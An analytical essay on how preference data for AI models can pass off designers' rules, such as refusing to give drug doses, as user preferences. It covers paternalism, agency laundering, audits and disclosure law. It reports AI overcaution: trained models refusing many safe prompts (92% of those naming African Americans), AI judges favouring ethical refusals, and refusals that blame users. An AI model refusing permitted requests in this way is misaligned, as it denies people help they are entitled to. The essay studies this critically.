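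Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one is making a mistake, because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The traveller who thinks the sedative is safe with wine is making a similar mistake. A user who enjoys long answers is not making a mistake unless the length defeats some other purpose they have.

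*The econ within or the econ above* defends trying to work out people's corrected preferences. It bases the correction on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, so it doesn't need an inner chooser. This may answer the psychological objection. But a designer who knows only that two attitudes conflict still can't tell which to correct, as with the two prices for the mug.

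Sunstein grants part of the criticism. In his example, an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. She would also have liked an expensive plan with better cover if the employer had enrolled her in that instead. Because she would approve of either plan, Sunstein accepts that someone has to ask directly which is better for her. He still thinks her judgment is useful, because it rules out any plan she would dislike. According to the summary in *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden answers that context-dependent preferences can't be used to decide which context to adopt.

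How much this matters depends on how many people are like Mary. Sunstein believes that most people have clear goals or know that they lack self-control. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control. The survey was small and informal, and people who admit to a general weakness may not want an assistant to correct it.

In *The community of advantage*, Sugden (2019) proposes to stop relying on preferences and to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give each person. He counts more opportunity as better than less, including the opportunity to change one's mind. He also thinks that a paternalist who wants to stop a woman from making a bad choice should take it up with her, not with "a self-appointed guardian".

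On this view, an assistant's designers should keep both long and short answers available and make it easy to switch. They should explain to the user why they favour short answers instead of deciding the matter in the labels. This is good advice where the choice affects only the user. *Preferences versus opportunities* objects that opportunity is no more reliable or informative than preference as a foundation. The objection has some force here, because designers who offer many options must still decide what to give a user who has expressed no preference.

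### Leaving some preferences out of the count

Other philosophers and economists defend setting aside certain preferences before adding up the rest. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this "laundering" in *Laundering preferences*, a 1986 essay. He starts from a problem for utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how far they satisfy people. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, a starving person's satisfaction from a meal is no different in kind from a sadist's satisfaction from cruelty. Goodin thinks some preferences are so perverse that they deserve no respect.

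The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi proposed two corrections to people's preferences in a 1977 essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. The first replaces the preferences people show with those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. He returned to this difference between actual and informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. The second correction excludes preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Harsanyi argued that a person who bears ill will remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality has no claim to be considered.

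Replacing a preference with an informed one and excluding malicious preferences need separate defences. The first is for the benefit of the person who holds the preference, so it faces the problem of the missing inner chooser. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, also objected that excluding decisions made in rashness or strong excitement is potentially hostile to liberty. Excluding malicious preferences is for the benefit of other people and doesn't depend on the malicious person having made a mistake.

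The exclusion of malice supports only limited filtering of preference data, because it applies to the voter's motive, which the data rarely record. The Arena voter who liked the dark comedy about a plane crash, for example, showed no ill will towards anyone. The exclusion also supports only ignoring a vote, not reversing it as Movva and colleagues did. To justify a reversal, a designer would need a further argument, for example that the reversed votes represent the views of victims whom nobody asked.

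Goodin and Harsanyi each give a reason for ignoring a preference, but neither argument justifies filtering in secret. Designers could state the reason to the person concerned, who has a fair claim to hear it if Harsanyi is right that they still belong to the moral community. Openness also helps catch mistakes, because a voter whom designers have wrongly taken for a sadist can object only after learning about the filter.

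Designers may reasonably withhold some details, such as the exact wording that triggers a filter, to make the filter harder to get round, but this doesn't justify hiding its existence or purpose. Sunstein holds that officials who change a default should tell the public, though he had mainly governments in mind. Telling people need not make a default less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well after people learned that someone had chosen it for its usual effect.

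### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the target at all. They think developers should train a system to meet the standards that suit its role, just as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They argue that much training already works this way. An annotator who judges which answer is more truthful is applying a standard of truthfulness, and the label is only evidence about how that standard applies.

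For a general assistant, they suggest starting from the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference shown in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help someone harm them directly.

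A role standard can conflict with what users like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might weaken users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken that control. The paper suggests that these ratings may mislead because users could come to regret the exchanges, but it also allows that people may really want to defer to an assistant. A role standard of supporting users' own judgment would rank those answers lower in both cases. This would serve the ends of users who would regret the exchanges, but it would override an end of those who truly want to defer, and designers would have to defend overriding it.

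Someone who thinks preferences are basic could reply that a role's standards matter only because people would want assistants to follow them. The two sides would then disagree partly about which question to ask people, since people may vote for flattery in a single comparison and still choose a rule against it. This reply brings the two positions closer, and designers can test whether people would choose such a rule.

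It is harder to say who should write the standards. A pharmacist's duties come largely from a profession and laws that the shop doesn't control, while an AI company can define the role of its own product. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is. They also warn of a "tyranny of creator values" if one powerful system were to plan for everyone. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also favours negotiated standards, and would let them override preferences in some circumstances. Until such a negotiation takes place, a company that labels answers by its own idea of a good assistant is still acting on its own judgment.

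### Varied suggestions for someone who wants more of the same

A reader finishes three crime novels and asks for ten more like them. Varied lists score higher in the preference data, so the assistant suggests six crime novels, two histories and two romances.

If the reader had asked only for ten good novels, variety might have been the better guess, because in Peng and colleagues' model a mixed list can raise the chance of one excellent choice. But this reader specified the genre. A designer could still defend the rule as a means to what readers want, arguing that they want a book they will enjoy and underestimate how soon they will tire of crime.

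Designers could test that defence by randomly giving some readers ten crime novels and others eight crime novels and two books from other genres. They would record which books people finished, then ask both groups which kind of list they wanted next. The rule would have good support if readers finished the unfamiliar books at least as often as the crime novels and then asked for mixed lists. If they enjoyed the unfamiliar books but still asked for crime, they would know what they were giving up, so the designer would have no mistake to correct.

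The designer may instead believe that people ought to read more widely. Evidence about what readers enjoy cannot establish this, because the belief is about what reading is for. As with news, an institution with a public mission, such as a library, has more justification for acting on that belief than a company that offers to find people what they ask for. Either could supply the ten crime novels and add two other books under a heading such as "Something different", so that readers still get everything they asked for and can see why the extra books are there.

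### A short answer for someone who likes long ones

Length is a better candidate for a default, because most requests don't mention it. Designers can build this default into preference data by marking the short answer as chosen when the prompt doesn't mention length, and the long one when the user asks for detail. An assistant trained on both kinds of pair should be brief until someone asks for more. If designers mark the short answer as chosen in every pair, they have made a fixed rule, and training will push the assistant toward short answers even when users ask for a full explanation.

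Thaler and Sunstein offer three approaches to setting a default when nobody can measure welfare directly. Planners can pick what most people would choose if asked, make everyone choose, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. To apply the third, designers could randomly start half their users on short answers and half on long ones, with a visible switch for changing the length.

| Leave short answers | Leave long answers | What the designers should do |
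|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | Make long answers the default |
| 5% | 40% | Make short answers the default |
| 40% | 40% | Ask each user |
| 5% | 5% | Look for other evidence |

In the last row, about 90% of users would keep whatever length they were given, like Mary with her health plan. Their staying doesn't show which length is better for them, so the designers would have to compare results, such as which group understood more, finished its tasks sooner or made fewer mistakes. If people learned as much from short answers in half the time, that would be a good reason to make them the default.

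Average results across users would not be a good reason to shorten answers for someone who has asked for long ones, because they don't show that this person is mistaken. The person may read for pleasure or like to see the reasoning. If someone who finds long answers hard to resist asks the assistant to keep them short, the limit isn't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because that person has consented to it.

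A default that people can change still steers them, as the retirement plans show, and in practice they can change it only if they know they can. Someone who has never seen a long answer may not realise they could ask for one. A company may also prefer short answers because they cost less to produce. That can be a legitimate reason to limit length, but the company should say so and not claim that brevity is for the user's benefit.

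### Refusing a dangerous request

Two people ask what dose of a sedative would make someone sleep for eight hours. One is a traveller who wants to take it on a plane, and the other wants to put it in a colleague's drink. Only refusing the traveller is paternalistic, because it protects them from a risk they chose, while refusing the other person protects the colleague from someone else's act.

A restriction can be paternalistic even when it stops one person from harming another. Dworkin counts a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic if smokers know the risk and accept it, even though the ban restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. A ban on polluting the air is different, because the people who breathe it have not agreed to the pollution. Refusing to help write a guide to sedatives for informed adults would be like the cigarette ban.

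Users' votes can't settle whether an assistant should put other people at risk without their consent, because the votes leave those people out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about copyright. Even if most users enjoyed an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories, that would not show that the assistant should reproduce them, and giving the copyright holders a veto might be fairer than counting votes.

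Designers still need evidence that refusing prevents harm. Let p be the share of askers who intend harm, u the increase in such a person's chance of success if they get the answer, H the harm they would do, and c the cost of a refusal to each innocent asker. Refusing does more good than harm if

p × u × H > (1 − p) × c

Suppose one asker in 10,000 intends harm, and the answer would raise that person's chance of success by ten percentage points. Refusing is worthwhile if the harm is at least about 100,000 times as bad as one needless refusal, as someone's death might well be. But if the leaflet in every packet gives the same dose, u is close to zero and the refusal protects hardly anyone. For help with a biological weapon, H could be so large that refusal is justified even when p and u are tiny. The formula assumes that all harms and costs can be added up. Supporters of a veto would dispute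 that, but they too would need some evidence that the refusal protects the person who holds the veto.

Ordinary users must not be able to turn off a rule that protects other people, because someone planning a poisoning would turn it off. Designers could make exceptions for people whose purpose they can check, such as hospital pharmacists.

Protecting the traveller calls for something milder. The philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If a stranger has no way to warn him, the stranger may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. Under what Dworkin calls soft paternalism, the stranger must let him cross once it is clear that he knows and has chosen freely. An assistant can usually give a warning, so it could explain that the sedative is dangerous with alcohol, ask what else the traveller takes, and then answer.

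Designers would need evidence to justify even that interruption, showing that many users don't know the risk and that the warning changes what they do. To justify a refusal, they would need evidence that warnings fail and that people who are refused don't turn to worse advice. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) notes that overly restrictive answers lead people to disengage or find ways around them, while uncritical compliance neglects a duty of care.

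Such evidence would not be enough to justify refusing a traveller who understands the danger and still wants the dose. To justify that, the designer would have to defend hard paternalism, the view that it is sometimes right to stop people from taking risks they fully understand. The case for intervening is strongest when the choice may not be free, as with a child or someone in a suicidal crisis. Dworkin suggests that people who know they could become depressed might all agree in advance to a short intervention. Designers could ask users whether they would accept such a rule for themselves, and look for evidence that the assistant can recognise a crisis without mistaking every tired traveller for someone in crisis.

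## What is wrong with calling a designer's judgment a user preference

A rule against giving sedative doses could be defensible against every objection to paternalism and still be falsely described as a user preference. If annotators marked the earplugs answer as better only because the guidelines told them to, the labels don't show that users preferred it, even if the rule protects many travellers. A company could also adopt a foolish rule and describe it accurately.

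Calling a designer's judgment a user preference is more wrong the further the guidelines move people from what they would have chosen themselves. In the invented experiment described earlier, answers without doses won 45% of the time when people chose for themselves and 80% when they followed the guidelines, so calling the 80% a user preference would be badly wrong. It would be nearly right if those answers had won almost 80% of the time when people chose for themselves.

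### Projects that contradict themselves

Coyne describes three ways an annotation project can go wrong when its designers are unclear about the annotators' role. One is self-defeat, where parts of the project work against each other. For example, designers might recruit a varied group to learn how different people suffer different harms, then average the differences away. Coyne also finds a minor case in InstructGPT, whose designers mostly wanted annotators to copy their judgments but also asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. That example is debatable because, as Coyne accepts elsewhere, designers may themselves want the labels to follow a standard that other people know better.

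Fragmentation happens when instructions are so vague that annotators take on different roles. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator could read that as company policy, another as a question about their own values, and a third as a question about what the community thinks. It would then be inaccurate to describe the resulting labels as either the company's view or the public's.

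Misattribution occurs when the public description doesn't match how the designers made the labels, or contradicts itself. Coyne considers this particularly serious because it affects who seems responsible. Designers who really leave a question to experts or a representative panel can say they had good reason not to interfere, and some of the responsibility moves to the people who decided. If the designers keep control, that responsibility stays with them, even though it appears to have moved.

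### How responsibility appears to move

Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). "Laundering" here means obscuring one's own responsibility, whereas Goodin used it for removing objectionable preferences before counting the rest. The paper's main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid her colleagues' anger, she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will abolish it. The table lists the definition's five conditions and applies them to an invented AI company.

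| Condition | The chair | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Is morally responsible for some matter | The curriculum | How its assistant answers |
| Gives someone or something else a part in the outcome | Appoints the committee | Has annotators apply its rule against doses |
| Implies that the other party is neutral, reliable or the like | Lets colleagues think the committee could decide either way | Calls the labels "user preferences" |
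| Thereby obscures its own part in the outcome | The decision looks like the committee's | The refusal looks like the users' wish |
| Therefore fails to account for the outcome | Says that the committee decided | Tells a traveller who complains that users prefer such answers |

The chair misleads her colleagues, but Rubel et al. think she wrongs them more deeply by preventing them from asking for her reasons. She would owe them those reasons even if abolishing the subject was the right decision.

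They contrast her with a second chair, who also expects the committee to abolish the subject but appoints it because she believes in democratic governance. The second chair has to explain only why she delegated. An AI company would be in the second chair's position if it let a representative panel decide about doses and was ready to accept either verdict, even if it had correctly predicted the result.

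The first chair is scheming, but the definition doesn't require that. Rubel and colleagues apply it to Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target people under antisemitic categories, and they say the charge would hold even if the company had only been negligent. With preference data, innocent explanations are often plausible. A researcher who downloads a file with "chosen" and "rejected" columns may repeat the description that came with it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers see disclosure mainly as a burden on themselves and don't gain the wider benefits of accountability. They may therefore disclose too little without meaning to deceive anyone. To show deceit, a critic would need evidence of what the designers knew and intended.

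### Policies mistaken for findings about people

Misattribution first causes harm when other researchers reuse the data. Anthropic's 2022 dataset is the best-documented case, because *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited both its contents and its use. By then, the dataset had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had trained more than 200 models on it.

The auditors read 4,200 answers marked as chosen in the harmlessness collection. The model had refused for safety reasons or helpfully explained the problem in only about 12% of them. In about 44% it had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 44% were harmful answers that were chosen because the alternative was worse. Someone who takes "preferred" literally would badly misread most of these labels.

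Models trained on the data also behaved in ways that nobody had asked for. The auditors trained GPT-2 Large, an old, small model, which refused 0.1% of safe prompts after training on the helpfulness labels alone and 34% after training on both collections. Refusals reached 92% for safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% for those that mentioned older people. The auditors link such gaps to differences in which groups each collection mentioned, and removing all the prompts that named a group cut refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%. People surely don't want assistants to refuse harmless questions about African Americans, and the annotators' instructions to provoke harmful answers are a more likely source of the pattern.

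The auditors then surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite the dataset. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the data as a benchmark for methods that optimise for human preferences, or cited it as background. That doesn't prove anyone misunderstood the data, since someone testing a training method may only need labels that follow some pattern.

Later researchers made a clearer mistake when they took the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Bai and colleagues' dataset as a general fact about safety. Some conflict is real, because a fully obliging assistant would help a murderer. But how often the two goals conflict in this dataset depends partly on the designers' instructions, which were opposite for the two tasks that produced the data. Bai and colleagues had mentioned the conflict as a possible limitation of their data. According to the audit, this caveat "gets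 lost in the literature", and half of the surveyed papers treat the conflict as a necessary consequence of making models safe.

### Systems scored against their own rules

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. If the same guidelines produced both the training and test labels, a high score shows that the model has learned the guidelines. In the invented experiment, a model that always favours the answer without doses would match 80% of the test labels but only 45% of the choices people made for themselves. The developer could still report 80% agreement with "human preferences".

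Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) acknowledged a similar problem in *Llama 2*, which reports tests of Meta's assistant Llama 2-Chat. They had people check answers to about 2,000 prompts for safety violations, and warned that the content standards were "likely to be biased towards" Meta's own models. For another comparison, they used GPT-4 as the judge because it was "not subject to our own guidance".

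A judge from another company may still share the first company's approach to safety. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares Arena users' votes on 49,938 pairs of answers with the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on the same pairs. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Users declared far more ties than the models, so the table leaves ties out to make the figures easier to compare.

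| Type of answer | Wins with users | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The models' judgments matched users' on ordinary answers and nearly matched them on technical refusals, such as "I don't have access to current news", but were much more favorable to ethical refusals. Pasch suspects that safety training caused the models to favor such refusals, but could not observe that training and takes no position on whether the users or the models were right. If developers used judges like these to choose between assistants and called the results preferences, an assistant that refused more would seem more popular than it was.

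Scoring a system with the same labels used to adjust it can exaggerate a real improvement. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) simulated this with search systems from a research competition, reordering each system's results using an AI assessor's labels and then scoring the new order with the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Human judgments confirmed that the reordering had helped, but the paper still calls the near-perfect scores invalid.

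In training, the effect may be smaller. *Autorubric* (2026) used one AI judge both to train a model and to test it, and the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When a different judge tested the model, the score rose from 0.772 to 0.795. The second judge scored freshly written answers, so the smaller gain may not come from the change of judge.

### Choices that users can't contest

When a company presents a policy as a fact about what people want, critics may not realise that they could ask for the reasons behind it. They may ask only for evidence, as they would with any factual claim.

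Uber provides a documented parallel. Its app encouraged drivers to work at times when Uber expected high demand to raise fares. If enough drivers responded, the higher fares could disappear. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of these fares: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the prompts. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, because Uber told drivers who felt tricked to blame the market. They do not apply the term to the app's reminders about earnings goals, since Uber openly said that these were meant to keep people driving. An AI company can similarly deflect responsibility for its designers' judgments by saying that users prefer the result.

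Houston's school district dismissed teachers partly on the basis of scores from a company's secret formula. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district said it would not correct an error in one teacher's score because that would mean recalculating everyone's. A court found that the district had violated the teachers' right to due process. Users of an assistant have far less at stake, but they are just as unable to inspect the labels that are said to record their preferences.

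The nearest evidence on assistants concerns how they word refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. The study doesn't examine how anyone described the training data. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns more generally that designers could obscure their own responsibility by stressing the role of the people a decision affects.

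Suppose the traveller complains that the answers never include a dose. If the company says the rule is there for safety, the traveller can ask whether a warning would have been enough. If it says users prefer such answers, the traveller seems to be in the minority. A critic might then survey users and find that most want the dose, and the company could reply that the rule was about safety all along. It can change its defence because the label doesn't show which claim the rule is based on.

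### Four defences of the label

One defence is that "preference" is a technical term. Physicists use "work" in a sense that differs from the everyday one, and machine-learning researchers can use "preference" for any pair of answers in which one is ranked above the other. Someone who runs DPO only needs to know which answer is marked as chosen and which as rejected.

That is a fair defence of using "preference" alone among specialists, but adding "human" or "user" specifies whose preference it is. The data for detecting invented facts, described earlier, came from a fixed rule, yet its makers called it a "human preference dataset". Specialists also use the word in its ordinary sense. Touvron and colleagues write that commercial assistants are "heavily fine-tuned to align with human preferences", which would mean little if a preference were only an ordered pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine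 Preferences* argues that standard practice assumes each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers what people want. It is a position paper and may overstate how naive its opponents are, but the misreadings of Anthropic's data suggest that the word can mislead even researchers, despite its technical sense.

Another defence is that the papers disclose their guidelines. This answers a charge of concealment well, especially for InstructGPT, whose designers said outright that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The defence is weaker once the data circulate without the paper, as the lost caveat about Anthropic's dataset shows. Readers also can't tell from published guidelines which labels depended on them.

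Companies can also argue that they are entitled to shape their own products. Coyne's criterion of property rights largely supports them on matters such as tone, which no independent fact or community standard settles. But if the decision is theirs, they lose nothing legitimate by saying so, and the criterion gives them no right to say that users made it. Similarly, a newspaper editor may decide which letters to print, but may not write one and sign it with a reader's name.

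The last defence is that designers' control keeps responsibility clear, but it does so only for people who know who has control, and the label "user preference" points them to someone else. Coyne takes this defence seriously too, because handing decisions to annotators spreads responsibility and could leave nobody answerable for harm. Rubel and colleagues cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Judges may consider its scores but must support their sentences with independent reasons, so they can't simply blame the software.

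Under Coyne's remaining criterion, legitimacy, designers have less room to decide for themselves. When reasonable people disagree and a decision affects the public, designers who rely on their own judgment risk elitism and paternalism. Coyne's example is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Although the result is a fact, Coyne would let a representative group decide whether the assistant should state it. A company that settled the question in its guidelines and called the labels the public's preference would be claiming that group's authority without consulting it.

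## How training data can disclose and justify designers' judgments

A company can describe its preference data accurately only if it knows, and is willing to say, which labels its own rules produced. Researchers have designed forms for documenting datasets, companies publish policies on how their assistants should behave, and some laws require disclosure. These documents reveal much about designers' aims and methods, but they rarely show which labels a particular rule changed.

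### Forms for documenting a dataset

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed doing the same for data. Their form covers why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what others should use it for. One question is whether the creators saved the raw data as well as the cleaned and labelled version. For the Arena votes that Movva and colleagues reversed, a good answer would describe the reversal and give the location of the original votes. But a datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so readers still wouldn't know which pairs had changed. The form also puts reversing a vote under the same heading as removing duplicates, although the two need different justifications.

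*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) focuses on annotators. Its questions cover the subjective parts of the task, the wording of the instructions, any viewpoints the designers sought out or screened out, and how individual answers relate to the final labels. OpenAI's screening of InstructGPT annotators for agreement with its researchers would belong in the answers. Of the two forms, this one comes closer to what preference data needs, but it was designed for human annotation and has no obvious place for a label that came from a language model or from a rule favouring the larger model's answer.

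Both forms are voluntary, and developers often give few reasons for their choices elsewhere. Coyne found that developers' reasons for how they choose annotators, word instructions and combine votes are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated" in technical reports.

### Published behaviour policies

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec's rules differ in who can override them. Hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply to everyone. Users can change a default such as objectivity only by asking explicitly, while the model may adjust its tone or format in response to hints. This helps readers judge whether a rule is paternalistic, because they can see which of the designers' judgments a user may overrule.

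OpenAI also acknowledges that these are judgments. It says that what counts as "helpful and safe" results from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and it hopes the Spec will help people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. On paper, that returns decisions about length and formatting to users. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deleted passages included "love humanity" and "be curious", which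 are more than matters of style, so someone still has to decide what counts as style, as with Arena's corrections.

In a passage of the revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against paternalism, saying that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may help a user reconsider an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A designer who marks the earplugs answer as chosen because travellers would prefer it on reflection does something very similar. The passage is about how the model should treat users, so it doesn't directly cover the people who make labels, but designers who follow a looser standard than the model should explain why.

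OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", and it doesn't describe the company's whole training process or every distinction in its internal policies. The contractor guides that leaked in September rewarded an "appropriately warm" style, and a reader of the October Spec can't tell whether OpenAI has since rewritten them. The Spec also usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, which makes it hard to match a set of labels to the version of the policy behind them.

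OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Spec. It reports that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though a small part of the rise came from judging older models by newer policies. These tests examine answers, so readers can't tell from a high score whether the behaviour came from users' votes, guidelines or reversed labels.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. Anthropic writes it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for the model and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The company also promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from its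 intentions, for example in system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Those disclosures would reveal training that failed, but not necessarily a reversed label that worked, because the resulting behaviour would match what Anthropic intended.

Anthropic's 2022 method drew a principle for each pair of responses, so the researchers could have linked each label to the policy behind it by saving the principle's number beside the label. The detailed reasons in the new constitution make it easier to debate, but tracing a label to any one passage would probably be harder.

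Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance for companies on writing model specs, and proposed some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

### What companies reveal about preference data

The best regular measure of disclosure gives little detail about preference labels. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several stricter, which may explain part of the fall. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit reports, compared with 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

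Several related indicators cover the instructions a company gives for producing human-generated data, the purpose of its synthetic data, and the purpose of each method it uses to process data. But their short definitions don't mention preference labels, and a company could meet all of them without revealing how many votes it had reversed. The indicator on instructions also covers only the five largest sources of human-generated data. A small collection of safety comparisons could fall outside those five and still have a large effect on the assistant.

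Designers can make a model available for download without disclosing how they made its training data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Outsiders can run these models and study their answers, but can't trace a refusal to a rule in the data.

### What the law requires

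The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring companies to explain their judgments. Providers of general-purpose models must document their key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also describe how they selected and filtered their data. A decision to reverse votes against refusals seems to belong in this documentation. But providers have to show it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request, and officials must protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model receive separate information about it, and users have no right to see either document. Free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

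The Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, has sections for public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and synthetic data. A reader may therefore learn that a company trained on users' conversations, but the template has no field for annotators' instructions or for labels that designers changed.

This division between private detail and public summary fits a wider pattern. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on disclosures that aren't made public. Such disclosures may help regulators catch a dishonest company, but they don't help a traveller find out why an assistant won't name a dose.

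California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. They must describe the types of labels in any labelled datasets and say whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. Read literally, this requirement covers reversing votes. But the law calls for only a high-level summary, so a company might comply with a sentence such as "we modified some labels to improve safety".

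A US executive order of July 2025 sets, for language models that federal agencies buy, two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies which documents to request, including cards that describe the model, system or data.

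The order thus accepts some judgments if vendors disclose them, but it applies only to judgments that someone considers ideological. A rule favouring short answers would hardly qualify, and people with different politics would disagree about whether many refusals do. The documents also go to the agencies, which need not publish them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. If a platform penalised similar items heavily enough for the penalty to be a main parameter, users could read about it and might be able to switch it off. The duty covers how a platform ranks items for users, so it wouldn't necessarily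 reveal what the platform did to its training labels.

### A record for each label

The following record is a proposal that no law or existing standard requires. It keeps the prompt and the two answers and adds six fields. The table shows what those fields would contain for each of the four ways the earplugs answer (B) could have become the chosen answer over the sedative answer (A).

| Field | User's choice | Guideline | Size rule | Reversed vote |
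|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | B | B | None | A |
| Who cast it | A visitor to a public site | A paid annotator | Nobody | A visitor to a public site |
| Instruction shown | Pick the better answer | Prefer answers without drug doses | None | Pick the better answer |
| Rule applied | None | No doses, before the vote | The larger model's answer wins | No doses, after the vote |
| Final label | B | B | B | B |
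| Reason | The voter chose it | The user's own good | A prediction of quality | The user's own good |

The standard format would hold only the fifth row, so all four columns would look the same. With the other rows, a researcher who wants to predict users' choices could keep the first column and restore the original vote in the fourth. A researcher studying safety rules could use the second and fourth columns.

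The "reason" field should identify whether the designer defends the rule as a prediction, as good for the user, or as protection for other people or the company. If a rule has several reasons, the record should list them all. Committing to reasons in advance would make it harder for a company to change its defence later.

Some rules would need extra entries in the record. If designers delete a pair, they should keep its record and leave the final label blank, or nobody will know that a vote existed. DivPO chooses which answers to pair, so its record would also need the selection rule and the scores of the answers left out.

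The record also can't show what the annotator in the second column would have chosen without the guideline. To find that out, a company would have to give a comparison group a neutral instruction, as in the experiment described earlier.

### Figures for the whole dataset

Few people would read thousands of records, so the proposal also includes a short public summary for each important rule. Each summary would give the share of labels the rule changed, results with and without it, and any evidence that users endorse it.

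Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and in 4,000 of them one answer gives a drug dose and the other doesn't. People choosing for themselves pick the answer with the dose 55% of the time. A rule that always favours the answer without the dose would reverse 2,200 labels, which is 2.2% of the dataset but 55% of the labels on these pairs. A company should publish both figures, because the first alone would make the rule look trivial even though it reverses most of the choices people made about drug doses.

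If the company had put the same rule in its guidelines, annotators would have followed it when they voted, and the number of reversed labels might be zero. The equivalent figure would then be the difference between the guided and comparison groups, which was 35 percentage points in the earlier example.

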